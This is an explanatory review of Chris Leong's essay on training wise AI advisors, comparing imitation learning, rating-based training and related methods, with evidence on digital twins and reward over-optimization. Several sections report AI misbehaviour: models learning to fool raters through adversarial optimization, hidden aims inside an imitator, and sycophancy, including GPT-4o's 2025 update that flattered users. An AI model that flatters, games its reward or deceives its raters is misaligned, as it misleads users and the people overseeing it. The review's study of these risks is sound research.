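# Chris Leong's overview of "obvious" approaches to training wise AI advisors

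## The essay, its purpose and its seven criteria

*An Overview of “Obvious” Approaches to Training Wise AI Advisors* is an essay by Chris Leong, an AI safety researcher, about how developers might train an AI to give wise advice. It compares four methods. Imitation learning means training models to reproduce what particular wise people would say. The direct approach means training one model on human demonstrations and ratings of good advice. The principled approach means trying to work out what wisdom is and building an AI that advises on that basis. The scattergun approach means training a model to pick relevant items from a fixed stock of wise sayings and anecdotes. Leong judges each method against seven criteria, mostly in short bullet points, and warns that the judgments are "essentially hot-takes".

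The essay was an entry in a 2024 competition on automating wisdom and philosophy, hosted by the research organisation AI Impacts. To explain the competition's purpose, Owen Cotton-Barratt wrote in *Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* that AI will take over more and more kinds of thinking, and that the ability to automate wise choices may fall behind the ability to automate clever ones. The competition drew 90 entries. Leong won $4,000, the third-largest prize, for this essay and *Some Preliminary Notes on the Promise of a Wisdom Explosion*, which is about whether a system of people and AIs could keep making itself wiser, according to AI Impacts' *Winners of the Essay competition on the Automation of Wisdom and Philosophy* (28 October 2024).

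Leong had submitted the two as a single essay, which mainly argued for imitation learning. The judges gave the winners feedback and a chance to revise before the announcement. Leong then split the text and toned down the case for imitation, which at least one judge had found unconvincing. The published overview still opens by stating that imitation is the most promising approach, gives it far more space than any other, and adds an appendix answering objections to it alone. The number of arguments the overview gives for or against each method is therefore a poor guide to which is best.

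### Why advisors and not agents

A wise AI advisor, in Leong's sense, gives advice, while people decide and act. An AI agent itself takes actions in the world, and much of the other work on wisdom in AI concerns agents. Leong assumes the focus on advisors in the overview and argues for it in a later draft, "Why the focus on wise AI advisors?", posted in *Chris_Leong's Shortform*, a page of brief pieces on the forum LessWrong.

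The draft starts from the claim that unaided human wisdom is not enough to get through the arrival of advanced AI. AI could do harm in many different ways, and one bad failure might be catastrophic. Experts disagree deeply about what to expect, let alone what to do. There is also little time, and societies mostly gain wisdom in hindsight, through painful experience. The faster a technology develops, the more they have to rely on foresight, which they have less of.

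That is an argument for wise AI of some kind. Leong prefers advisors because people who remain part of the system can make up for an AI's weaknesses. A less capable model may then be good enough, since wise people are not always highly intelligent either. Leong expects less exposure to problems of inner alignment as a result, that is, to whether a trained model actually pursues the goal it was trained on. An advisor's task may also be easier than an agent's, because an advisor only has to lead people to the right decision, while an agent has to act well every time.

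Companies already sell chatbots that give advice, but Leong thinks a separate product for people who face critically important decisions would give its maker better incentives. Leong's reason is that the average chatbot user brings little background to a question, which rewards sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The argument is plausible but far from certain, because powerful people also like to hear that they are right and pay more to hear it.

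In a thread in *All of Chris_Leong's Comments + Replies*, the commenter Yair Halberstadt asked why wise advisors would avoid the general problems with other AI. They would not avoid all of them. Leong concedes that the plan presupposes aligned advisors, and claims only that it lowers the risk. Bad advice causes harm through the person who follows it, so leaving the decision to a human is a safeguard only if that person can tell good advice from bad. How often people can do so depends a great deal on whether they can see and test the reasons behind the advice.

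### What "wise" means, and Delaney's objection

The overview deliberately leaves wisdom undefined. In the companion essay, Leong adopts "an expansive definition" and asks readers to test the arguments against their own idea of wisdom, because a fixed definition might narrow the discussion too early. The later draft adds that philosophers have argued about the nature of wisdom for millennia and will probably not settle the question before someone builds AI with general human-level abilities. It suggests working instead on particular abilities, such as making wise strategic decisions, persuading people without manipulating them, and finding solutions that benefit all sides.

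This is reasonable for a survey of methods but awkward for training, which requires a target. Someone has to choose the wise people to imitate or tell raters what to reward, and two developers who use the same method with different ideas of wisdom will end up with different advisors. No one can measure which of two methods produces more wisdom without first settling, at least roughly, what counts as wisdom.

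The competition's working definition of wisdom, from Cotton-Barratt, was something like "thinking/planning which is good at avoiding large-scale errors". Cotton-Barratt contrasted this with a plan whose steps are each clever but together lose sight of the original goal. Oscar Delaney, in *Tentatively against making AIs ‘wise’* (2024), a runner-up in the same competition, rejected that definition, arguing that it describes generals and logistics experts and comes too close to plain good thinking. Delaney held that intuition sets wisdom apart, in that a person with enough experience can quickly reach a good view of a new case.

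Delaney compares wisdom to the policy network in AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go. This network has learned from vast numbers of games to pick out promising moves almost at once, while another part of the program searches through possible continuations move by move. The policy network can suggest a move but cannot explain it. Similarly, people can easily say that someone seems suspicious but may not know why they think so, and the reasons they give afterwards are often not the ones that led them to that view.

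Delaney concludes from this that safety requires people to be able to check an AI's reasoning, because early advanced AIs might have better intuitions than people without being reliable enough to trust blindly. Delaney would therefore build a "Peter Singer AI", named after the moral philosopher, which works out the consequences of widely shared moral intuitions in steps that anyone can inspect, rather than a "Dalai Lama AI", full of insights whose basis nobody can follow. People would keep supplying the wisdom themselves, at least until they had strong grounds to trust the machines. David Manley, a philosopher and one of the judges, expressed a similar view in AI Impacts' announcement, writing that people will probably want to inspect an AI's whole chain of philosophical reasoning "rather than trust its philosophical hunches".

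Leong replied in the comments under Delaney's essay that his own position was "the exact opposite", but gave no argument there and only linked to the companion essay and the notes on advisors. In the expanded version of those notes, he answers that the problem depends on how wisdom is defined. Some researchers equate it with metacognition, the ability to monitor and steer one's own thinking, and expect it to make AI easier to explain. Leong admits that the difficulty is real under his own definition. Public institutions may owe citizens reasons that a private decision-maker does not. Everyone should use checkable methods as far as possible, but Leong doubts that these are enough for the largest decisions about AI. Where they fall short, developers can test the advisors, and users can consult a pool of them and take dramatic action only when a large enough share agree.

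Delaney has the stronger argument. Agreement among a pool of advisors is good evidence only if they make their mistakes independently, and advisors that share an underlying model and much of their training data will share many mistakes. Tests help most where the right answer soon becomes known, which is rarely the case with the decisions Leong has in mind. Delaney's remedy is weaker than the diagnosis, though. A transparent argument can be valid at every step and still answer the wrong question, and somebody has to notice when it does. If human judgment is as inadequate as Leong believes, relying on people to supply the wisdom doesn't solve the problem.

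The two positions are also less opposed than they appear in the exchange. A user can test a suggestion without knowing how the advisor arrived at it. If the advisor points out that a plan depends on a supplier who has failed before, the user can look up the supplier. Delaney's objection applies fully to verdicts given without reasons and to advice supported only by the advisor's reputation for wisdom.

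### How developers would train such a model

All four methods build on language models. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text to predict what comes next. The resulting base model can continue a text in almost any manner, wise or foolish, and does not yet behave like an assistant. Fine-tuning trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of data and shifts its behaviour towards that data.

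Supervised learning, a form of fine-tuning, trains a model to copy examples, such as questions paired with good answers. Imitation learning similarly aims to make the model answer as a particular person would, including where that person is wrong.

In reinforcement learning, a model produces an answer, the answer receives a score, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) takes these scores from people's ratings. Developers usually train a second model to predict those ratings, so that they can score far more answers than people could read. The method can teach a model things that its trainers could not have written themselves. But it rewards whatever raters like, which sometimes includes answers that only look good.

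Leong would ideally use imitation learning without reinforcement learning, though this might not be possible. The direct approach would probably combine supervised learning with RLHF. The scattergun approach would probably also use RLHF, but only to teach a model which of its stored sayings to show. The training method for the principled approach is undecided, because it depends on what the principles turn out to be and whether anyone can get them into a model.

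### The seven criteria

One invented case can illustrate all the methods. The head of an AI lab asks an advisor whether to delay the release of a new model for more safety tests. The safety team wants two more months because one test gave an ambiguous result. A rival lab will probably release a similar model within weeks. Nobody can look up the right answer, the consequences may take years to show, and the head of the lab may already favor one option.

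Leong assigns no numbers or weights to the criteria and gives verdicts in phrases such as "pretty weak" or "quite poor". This matters because the criteria can conflict, and a reader who cares most about safety will rank the methods differently from one who wants the wisest possible advice.

*Base power* is a method's ability to produce an extremely wise advisor. A weak advisor might tell the head of the lab that haste is risky, while a strong one might notice that the extra tests would not settle the ambiguous result, or ask whether the rival would agree to wait too.

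*Feasibility* is how practical the system is to build. A method that requires years of work from a dozen admired people, or a finished theory of wisdom, could have great base power but fail to produce an advisor in time for the decision.

*Adversarial optimization* is training that leads a model to work against its users, for example by learning to fool the people who rate it. If lab heads tended to give high ratings to advice that backed the release they already wanted, training on those ratings could produce an advisor that recommends release, with well-written reasons, whatever the tests found. Leong worries that training a model hard on wisdom will lead to adversarial optimization, and uses "safe LLM" to mean a language model that developers have made less prone to it by keeping it small, using less RLHF or fine-tuning it only lightly. These limits probably reduce the model's base power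 somewhat.

*Application of principles* concerns how a system helps users apply a general maxim to a particular case. "Better safe than sorry" and "the perfect is the enemy of the good" both bear on the release. The head of the lab needs to know which one to follow and how much time and testing it calls for. Good help of this kind would often include reasons, but a system could also apply a maxim without showing why it fits. None of the seven criteria covers whether the user can check the advisor's reasoning, the property Delaney cares about most.

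*Generalization* is how well a method works out of distribution (on cases unlike those the model was trained on). Advisors on AI will meet such cases constantly. Most past decisions about delaying a product concerned software that the maker could fix after release. If the lab's new model could do harm that a later fix wouldn't undo, those precedents might mislead the advisor.

*Wisdom explosion potential* is whether a method could help start a wisdom explosion, Leong's term for a system, possibly of people and AIs together, repeatedly improving its own wisdom until it is superhuman. Besides getting this release right, the lab's advisor would have to help the staff build a wiser advisor, which would then help them build the next.

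Advice meets the *holisticity* criterion when it comes from one coherent outlook rather than a mixture of incompatible ones. In Leong's example, the investor Warren Buffett might give wise advice on becoming wealthy and the Dalai Lama on spiritual development, but these may be separate paths, and what is wise on one could be foolish on the other. Combining principles that each work well within their own system can therefore produce very bad advice. Leong values a single outlook for its consistency and for the commitment it allows. Someone who devotes themselves fully to programming or to art, for example, may do better than someone who splits their time and succeeds at neither.

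The release decision shows why committing to one outlook can help. Advice that averages "release now" and "wait two months" might recommend one month of tests, which could be too short to settle the ambiguous result but long enough to let the rival go first. But Leong says only that commitment is "sometimes" valuable, and the qualification is needed because the head of a lab has both commercial and safety duties and cannot drop either. A limited release to a few hundred outside testers while the safety team finishes its work draws on both outlooks and may be better than what either would recommend alone.

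## Imitating people judged to be wise

Imitation learning starts from a list of people instead of a definition of wisdom. A developer picks philosophers, scientists, policy advisors or communicators whose judgment it respects and trains a model to imitate each one. Users then question several of these models.

### From internet text to a simulated person

Leong roughly outlines the training in six steps, but admits to not knowing enough about frontier models to be sure that the plan is good. The first step is ordinary training on internet text. The second is fine-tuning on clean text, so that the model stops occasionally producing rubbish. The third uses examples of the formats an advisor needs, such as articles and chat logs, regardless of quality. The fourth uses high-quality material: published philosophy essays, and conversations in which people really try to answer the question. The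 fifth trains the model on the writings and conversations of all the chosen people together. The sixth produces a separate version for each person.

The scarcest data, the person's own writing, is used last. Even a prolific author leaves only a few million words, far too few to teach a model language or facts. By the last step, the model has already learned both and only has to learn how this person differs from other thoughtful people.

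The separate version can be a full fine-tune or a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter, a small add-on to a shared model. A language model consists largely of matrices, which are big tables of numbers. LoRA leaves each original matrix W unchanged and trains two thin matrices, B and A, so that the model computes with W + BA. If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 16, B and A together hold about 131,000, less than 1% of that. A lab could therefore keep one large model and swap in a different adapter for each advisor.

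Wise people also joke and chat idly, so training on everything they said could weaken the habit of serious discussion learned in the previous step. Leong suggests putting labels at the start of each text, for instance one for serious discussion and one for a speaker identified as wise. The developer then puts the same labels before a user's question to steer the model towards the serious register. These labels cannot distinguish a person's mistaken serious remarks from their sound ones.

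Suppose the head of the AI lab, who must decide whether to hold back a model for two more months of safety tests, can consult simulations of an engineer who investigated accidents, a diplomat who negotiated between hostile governments, and an experimental scientist. The engineer might answer that an unexplained test result counts as a failure until someone explains it. The diplomat might advise calling the rival lab first, because neither lab would lose its position if both delayed. The scientist might doubt that two more months of the same test would settle anything and propose a different test that takes ten days.

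The lab could then have them debate. The scientist might object that the engineer's rule comes from aircraft, where investigators can take the suspect part out and examine it. The engineer might reply that the lab should be more cautious with a model nobody can take apart, and ask the diplomat how the lab would know that the rival was really waiting. Leong expects such exchanges to show which principle fits the case, because each simulated person's principles come with the circumstances in which they apply, which a bare maxim like "better safe than sorry" leaves out.

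### Whether imitation is a safer target

Leong's main safety argument concerns what happens if training produces a model that fools its trainers. If the training target is "Y is wise", people end up believing bad advice, whereas if it is "X would say Y", they end up with a false belief about X, which Leong thinks is less likely to do harm. Leong adds that trainers can check a claim about X by asking X, while finding out that Y is unwise may take years and cost a great deal. Reliable data on what X said is also easier to collect than reliable data on what would have been best.

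The first of these points is weak once someone uses the advisor. If the simulated engineer wrongly recommends release, the head of the lab has a false belief about the engineer and also a reason to release the model. The lab is protected because somebody can easily check the recommendation by phoning the engineer. Imitation also has an advantage that Leong does not spell out. Testing whether someone has good judgment is slow, and at least part of that testing has already happened over the person's career. The developer still has to judge whether a good record in one field will carry over to another.

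For dead authors, Leong proposes withholding some of their writings from training and testing the model on those. This is difficult because the base model's training data probably already includes their published works. The withheld texts would have to be unpublished, or at least absent from the internet text used in the first step.

Plain imitation also removes one cause of manipulation. When a model learns to match X's words, no rater scores its answers, so nothing in the training favors an answer for being persuasive. The remaining worry is inner alignment, because a system might predict a person well through an internal process with aims of its own. Comparing its answers with X's would not reveal those aims while the predictions stayed accurate. Cohen and Hutter, in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that even advanced imitation learners would probably not cause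 human extinction. They rebut six arguments to the contrary, most of which involve a subroutine inside the learner. Their conclusion supports Leong on the worst outcomes, but an advisor that avoids those outcomes can still give poor advice.

A more ordinary risk is that faithful imitation copies a person's motives along with their judgment, so a model of someone who opposes the lab might work against the lab.

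### The living, the dead and the paid

Many historical figures left large bodies of text, but nobody can get more from them. Leong suspects that imitation will be accurate enough only with living people who take part willingly. They can answer the questions the advisor will face, reconsider views that seem to conflict, and write out reasoning they would normally find too obvious to mention. Developers can also ask them the questions on which the model is especially unsure of their answers. Leong adds that as participants use wise AI and grow wiser, they become better people to imitate.

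*Redefining Research Crowdsourcing* (2025) tested a version of asking when unsure. A model answered survey questions for a crowd worker when its confidence exceeded 75% and passed the rest to the worker. It answered 51.1% of the questions itself, and those answers were off by an average of 0.97 points on a seven-point scale. An error of that size is tolerable in market research, but in advice it could be the difference between mild and firm support for a release.

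To imitate someone who has died, Leong suggests asking experts what that person would probably have said about present questions, and training a separate model for each main school of interpretation. This reflects the uncertainty about the person's views, but the user then consults a scholar's idea of the person, who can't be asked whether the model's answers are right.

The wisest people may refuse to take part, so Leong says the power of the method depends hugely on whom a developer can recruit. Paid participants may also drift towards answers the company likes. Leong still considers paying them better than paying raters, because participants are paid to be themselves, while raters apply the company's idea of a good answer. This argument is probably right about a single answer but less convincing about the choice of participants, because a company can hire people who already agree with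 it.

### How well models imitate individuals

Most of the evidence comes from "digital twins" of ordinary survey respondents. Researchers usually build these by prompting a model rather than retraining it. They give it a person's past answers and ask it to answer new questions as that person would.

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports 19 new preregistered studies of people who had already answered more than 500 questions. The studies measured 164 outcomes, on topics such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms and the sharing of misinformation. Each twin was scored by how close its answers came to the person's, where 1 is a perfect match. The twins scored 0.748, only slightly above the 0.746 of a model that knew just 14 demographic facts. A model with no personal information scored 0.734, and random answers scored 0.629.

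The twins were better at telling people apart than the model given only demographics. Their correlation with people's answers averaged about 0.20, against 0.145. But the twins' answers were closer to those of the model with no personal information than to those of the people they imitated, and they varied less than people's answers on 154 of the 164 outcomes. Peng and colleagues also tried other models, including Gemini 3 Pro, and a version of GPT-4.1 fine-tuned on the respondents' data, but none did much better.

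A more encouraging result comes from Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, who held two-hour interviews with 1,052 Americans. The original version became well known for a figure of 85%, which is the twins' accuracy divided by the rate at which people repeated their own answers two weeks later. A revised version reruns the simulations with Claude Opus 5.5, a recent Anthropic model, on questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American opinion survey:

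| Method | Answers matched |
|---|---|
| Always giving the sample's most common answer | 59.3% |
| Demographics only | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% |

The first row shows that always giving the most common answer already reaches about 75% on the same relative scale as the famous figure. Still, the gain from the interviews is real, and the best-informed simulations agreed more often with the person than with a generic simulation, the reverse of what Peng and colleagues had found.

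The newer model may explain part of the difference, but the questions probably matter more. Park and colleagues asked about politics, religion and family. They removed questions that duplicated the interviews, but the interviews still contained the answer to about one scored question in ten and grounds for inferring it for about four in ten. Peng and colleagues used new studies on varied subjects, which is closer to what an advisor on AI would face. But a philosopher's collected works contain far more relevant reasoning than a survey does, so neither result applies directly to imitating a philosopher.

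Park and colleagues also trained a LoRA adapter for a smaller open model, which raised its accuracy from 69.0% to 75.2%. This result is encouraging for Leong's pipeline, but the setup was different. They trained one adapter for all participants, using other participants' answers to the same questions that were in the test. Leong would train a separate adapter for each person and use it on questions that nobody has answered yet.

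The form of the record may also matter. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) studied 500 members of a German panel, using 183 held-out questions. When the full record was available, every model did better with a raw history of a person's past answers than with a written summary of the person. But Park and colleagues lost less than one percentage point when they replaced the interviews with bullet-point summaries. Until someone tests this on real advisors, the safer choice for a developer is to keep the original texts.

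*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) is an older study and the closest precedent for a simulated sage. Researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on the works of Daniel Dennett, a philosopher of mind. They then asked Dennett ten philosophical questions and collected four answers to each from the model. Experts on Dennett's work picked out his real answer 51% of the time and readers of a philosophy blog 48%, compared with 20% for guessing. Ordinary participants did little better than chance. Yet some of the model's answers were far from Dennett's views, so it was easier to imitate his style than his views. Anna Strasser, one of the researchers, told Vice (*In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*) that they preferred a living philosopher to Kant partly because they could ask what he thought of the generated answers. They also asked for his permission. Dennett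 died in 2024, so the same model would now count as a model of a historical figure.

### Answers and judgment

Besides predicting a person's answers, an advisor has to reach the conclusion that person would have reached after thinking about something new, and give the reasons. Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, distinguishes resembling a particular person from resembling people in general, and notes that existing tests of the former mostly cover questionnaires. One test that goes beyond questionnaires, *TwinVoice* (2025), found that models were better at picking a person's real reply from a list than at writing one. They kept to the person's opinions and vocabulary fairly well, but did worse on tone and on recalling details of the person's life.

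Park and colleagues came nearer to real choices by having participants play economic games for money. The interviews and surveys did not help the model predict what people would do in these games. The twins' average error was 0.29 on a scale from 0 to 1, against 0.27 with demographics alone and 0.28 for simply predicting the average choice. People who played again two weeks later differed from their earlier choices by 0.21. The games are a long way from strategic advice, but the result is a reason not to treat a good survey score as evidence that a model has copied someone's judgment.

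*Work Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for professional work, proposes a better test. Researchers would give the twin some cases that the person has already decided from comparable information, and compare its answers with those of an assistant that knows only the person's preferences. The survey also distinguishes how faithfully a twin imitates a person from how good its work is. This distinction both helps and hurts the approach Leong describes. A twin that drifts towards the base model may still give sensible advice, but the user is then getting the base model's advice under a famous person's name.

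### Choosing the figures

Advice about AI will often concern situations that none of the people chosen for imitation have faced. Leong answers that choosing a person means choosing a way of handling unfamiliar cases, including a way of noticing that they are unfamiliar. A cautious engineer who says "I have never seen a failure like this" is useful in exactly those cases. People also invent new principles when their old ones don't apply, and Leong expects imitations of them to do the same.

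Imitating people judged to be wise is the most attractive idea in the essay and the least tested. A model could learn everything a scientist concluded without learning how that scientist would approach a field that doesn't exist yet. The tendency of twins to fall back towards the base model suggests the same problem, since they probably do so most where the person's record is least informative.

Leong admits that the choice of people is subjective but replies that a developer who trains on ratings also makes subjective choices, only less visibly, and that outsiders can read and dispute a list of names. Different groups can pick different advisors, and the first few advisors can help identify who is missing. These are good replies. But Leong also expects many of the choices to make little difference, because different wise people would make similar recommendations and debate would limit the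 damage from a poor pick. That fits badly with the claim that good or bad selection determines how well the advisors handle new cases, and with another advantage Leong claims, that users will trust simulated people less blindly because they disagree so widely.

Sceptics may also say that even the wisest people are inconsistent, so an advisor imitating one of them may not offer a coherent outlook. Some evidence supports this: Park's participants changed about a fifth of their survey answers within two weeks, and one of Dennett's replies to the researchers was in tension with his early work. Living participants can clear up some contradictions when asked. Others may come from a sound change of mind, and a model trained on forty years of someone's writing needs dates on the texts to tell early views from late ones.

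### Making the advisors wiser than their originals

An AI that imitates a wise person can be, at best, as wise as that person. Leong lists several ways to go beyond this. The simplest is to ask "What if you knew X?", using a system that retrieves relevant documents and adds them to the prompt. For example, the simulated engineer could read the lab's test report before answering. In self-consistency, the model answers the same question many times and the system keeps the most common conclusion. In debate, advisors attack each other's arguments in front of a judge or the user.

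Iterated distillation and amplification is more ambitious. Many copies of an advisor first divide a hard question among themselves and combine their results, which is slow but should give a better answer than one copy could. Developers then train a new model to produce such answers directly, and repeat the process with copies of that model. Leong is most optimistic about a looser arrangement in which swarms of advisors organize themselves. Leong also suggests that methods borrowed from human groups may suit imitations especially well, because the people they imitate argued with and consulted others.

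The retrieval method is the easiest to defend, since the real engineer can read the same report and answer the same question. The other methods, including debate, have trouble with mistakes that advisors built on the same base model share. Self-consistency removes random errors, but if an advisor's answers are biased towards the base model's, the most common answer will be too.

Amplification also gives up much of what made imitation safe. The engineer can't tell anyone what a thousand copies of the engineer would conclude after a month of discussion. The further the system moves beyond the original person, the more its users have to judge whether its advice is wise, and imitation was supposed to avoid that difficult question. A developer could limit this problem by showing the living person the argument for the new answer at each stage and asking whether they endorse it. This is a weaker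 test than checking whether the system predicts what the person would say, since people can endorse a persuasive mistake.

### Nguyen's doubt and Leong's wider view

Linh Chi Nguyen was the judge who had found the case for imitation unconvincing. In comments that AI Impacts published with the results, Nguyen called the analysis of the proposals reasonable but not outstanding, and valued the overview more than the case for imitation. Nguyen added that bullet points often hide gaps in an argument that become visible when the author writes it out. One such gap is the conflict between choices that make little difference in the end and choices that decide everything.

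In *Reflections on AI Wisdom, plus announcing Wise AI Wednesdays*, posted on 29 May 2025, Leong broadened the project from wise AI advisors "via Imitation Learning", its original label, to wise AI advisors in general. Leong still found imitation particularly promising, but thought it would be arrogant to claim to know the one true path without much more investigation. Leong also urged people to work on theory and practice at the same time, because those who work only on theory easily overlook practical problems that could make a project fail.

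Imitation could remain useful even if another method proves better. Leong recommends building imitations first either way, because they are relatively easy to make and could help plan the project, choose its staff and write training examples for a more conventional model.

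## Training on ratings of advice, written freely or chosen from a fixed set

Leong's direct approach would train an AI on people's ratings of how wise its advice is. This is very feasible because developers already train commercial chatbots partly on ratings of their answers. The scattergun approach also uses ratings, but only to train the AI to choose from a fixed set of sayings and anecdotes. Both approaches depend on whether raters can recognize wise advice.

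### Two advisors for the head of the lab

In the direct approach, a developer might hire experienced people to write answers to several thousand dilemmas and train a base model to copy them. The model would then write two answers to each of many new dilemmas. For the delayed release, it might recommend waiting in one answer, because nobody understands the ambiguous test result, and releasing now with close monitoring in the other. Raters would pick the better answer, a reward model would learn to predict their choices, and reinforcement learning would train the advisor to write answers that the reward model scores highly. The finished advisor could discuss the test and the rival lab and answer follow-up questions, so Leong rates it "pretty good" at helping users apply principles.

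A scattergun advisor might choose from 1,000 stored items. If the head of the lab asks about the release, it could show "strike while the iron is hot", "measure twice, cut once" and an account of the space shuttle Challenger, which NASA launched in 1986 after engineers warned about the cold. It learns from past users' ratings which items to show for which questions. The head of the lab still has to work out which item fits, since the two proverbs give opposite advice.

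### Why wisdom is hard to rate

Raters need some idea of what wisdom is, and even specialists disagree about that. Some psychologists define it as expertise in difficult matters of life (the Berlin Wisdom Model), while others emphasize the common good (balance theory). A rater with the first view might prefer the answer that shows the best understanding of the lab's position, while a rater with the second might prefer the one that gives more weight to the public.

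A developer who doesn't want to trust any one person will use many raters, and Leong expects this to merge their views inconsistently. Suppose three raters rank the options like this:

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Release now | Limited release | Wait |
| B | Limited release | Wait | Release now |
| C | Wait | Release now | Limited release |

Two of the three raters prefer releasing now to a limited release, two prefer a limited release to waiting, and two prefer waiting to releasing now. A reward model gives each answer a single score, so it can't represent these circular preferences. If the raters compare every pair equally often, all three answers get the same score. An irrelevant feature, such as how fluently each answer is written, may then determine which one the advisor learns to give.

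A developer could wait some years and rate the advice by its results. But a reckless release may turn out well by luck, so judging the advisor this way would take many varied cases. Raters also bring unexamined assumptions. If they all assume that the lab must either release or wait, they may mark down as irrelevant an answer that suggests asking the rival to wait too.

The wording of a question can also reveal what the user hopes to hear, and Leong thinks this is especially likely with questions about wisdom. Someone who asks "Should we really hold back a model over one unclear test?" probably hopes to hear no. A small public test called *epistemic-bench* measures the influence of such wording by asking a question neutrally and then again with the hoped-for answer included. In one example, the parent of a toddler with a peanut allergy suggests that one tiny bite won't really hurt. The advice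 should be the same in both versions. The question about holding back a model is harder to test this way, because the head of the lab may have good reasons for leaning towards release, and a wise advisor would take them into account.

Even an honest, careful rating can mislead. In Leong's example, Adam rates a piece of advice as wise because he assumes people will understand it in one way, but Bob reads it in another way that is just as reasonable but very unwise. The advice might be "Don't release until you are comfortable with the result." Adam, a safety engineer, takes this to mean that the lab should find the cause of the result. Bob, who runs the lab, is already comfortable, so he releases the model. Vague advice sometimes leads to a wise decision because the user fills in the gaps well, but the advisor then gets credit for the user's wisdom.

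Ratings of advice also depend on how researchers ask for them. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), a blinded comparison of AI and human advice on well-being, found that small changes in how researchers framed the request for preferences changed the ranking of the models. The older GPT-4o also beat GPT-5 on most dimensions of advice quality, so general progress in AI does not guarantee better-rated advice.

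### Goodhart's law and the over-optimization curve

Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured the effect in language models. Human ratings were too expensive for the purpose, so a large "gold" reward model took the raters' place and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimized a language model against the smaller ones, and checked the results with the gold model. With reinforcement learning, the gold score R followed

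R = d(a − b ln d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's probabilities have moved from those of the starting model. The constants a and b depend on the reward model and its data. If a = 1 and b = 0.5, for example, the slope of the curve, a − b − b ln d, reaches zero when ln d = 1. Quality peaks there, at d ≈ 2.7 with R ≈ 1.36, and is back to zero at d ≈ 7.4, where the advisor is no better than before training. Meanwhile the smaller reward model's score keeps rising, so a developer who watched only that score would see steady improvement.

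More data reduced the decline, but with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the reward models did little better than chance. That threshold could be an obstacle for a developer who wanted to use only ratings made years later, once the results of the advice were known.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences without a separate reward model. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) derived a limit on the gain possible with a given amount of data. The limit grows roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller. Going from a thousand comparisons to a million doubles the logarithm, which raises the limit by only about 41%. Their experiments,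 with up to 300,000 comparisons, fitted the formula closely.

Gao's and Aouad's experiments treat the gold model's scores as correct by definition and measure what goes wrong when a model learns raters' preferences imperfectly. In training a wise advisor, there is also a gap between what raters prefer and what is wise, and collecting more of the same ratings does not narrow it.

### What flattery does to ratings and to users

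OpenAI encountered this second gap in April 2025, when it released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and began to withdraw it three days later. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down, had together weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The launch process included no specific test for sycophancy. Some expert testers had felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI released the update because users in a small trial liked it.

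In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. That may not be enough, because training on satisfaction measured over weeks can still reward flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 1,364 people either discussed personal matters with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging AI for three weeks or used no AI. People generally preferred to take advice from friends and family, but this preference was 0.37 points weaker on a seven-point scale among users of the sycophantic AI than among users of the neutral one. The difference lasted all three weeks and came largely from users feeling understood.

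*Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest set of experiments on personal advice. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. In one experiment, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done. Those with the endorsing model rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were half a point less willing to apologize or otherwise repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher in quality, so training on those ratings would teach a model to endorse users' actions.

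But this comparison was with an AI that disapproved, so it can't show whether people would have done better with no AI. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, included a group without a chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a pool of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give away, after saying which way they were leaning. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that it was 29 percentage points more likely to raise an argument when the argument supported the user's leaning. Yet it moved choices away from those leanings, by 0.22 standard deviations on average, and made people more accurate on tasks with a right answer. A chatbot prompted to flatter more had a weaker effect, and participants found it less useful and less enjoyable.

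The second experiment is encouraging about AI advice in general, because useful information can outweigh a flattering tone and users do not want endless flattery. It is less reassuring about the head of the lab, who has a reputation at stake and much more invested in one answer than someone doing a short experimental task. Even a mild preference for agreeable answers matters in training, because reinforcement learning applies it repeatedly.

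### Attempts to measure wisdom directly

A developer who distrusts ratings needs another way to test an advisor. *Rationality Check! Benchmarking the Rationality of Large Language Models* (2025) combines questionnaires, tests and games to measure the rationality of individual and group decisions. Its measure is close to Cotton-Barratt's idea of wisdom as thinking that avoids large errors, but it leaves out most of the experienced intuition that Delaney had in mind.

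*Aristotelian Virtue Profiling of LLMs through Ethical Dilemmas* (2026) scores models on five virtues with a questionnaire. Practical wisdom had the highest average score, 90.4 out of 100, compared with 76.9 for temperance. GPT models averaged 92.3 for wisdom and Llama models 87.4. If almost every model scores around 90, the test is little help to a developer choosing between two advisors. It also measures which answers a model picks, whereas an advisor has to help another person decide well.

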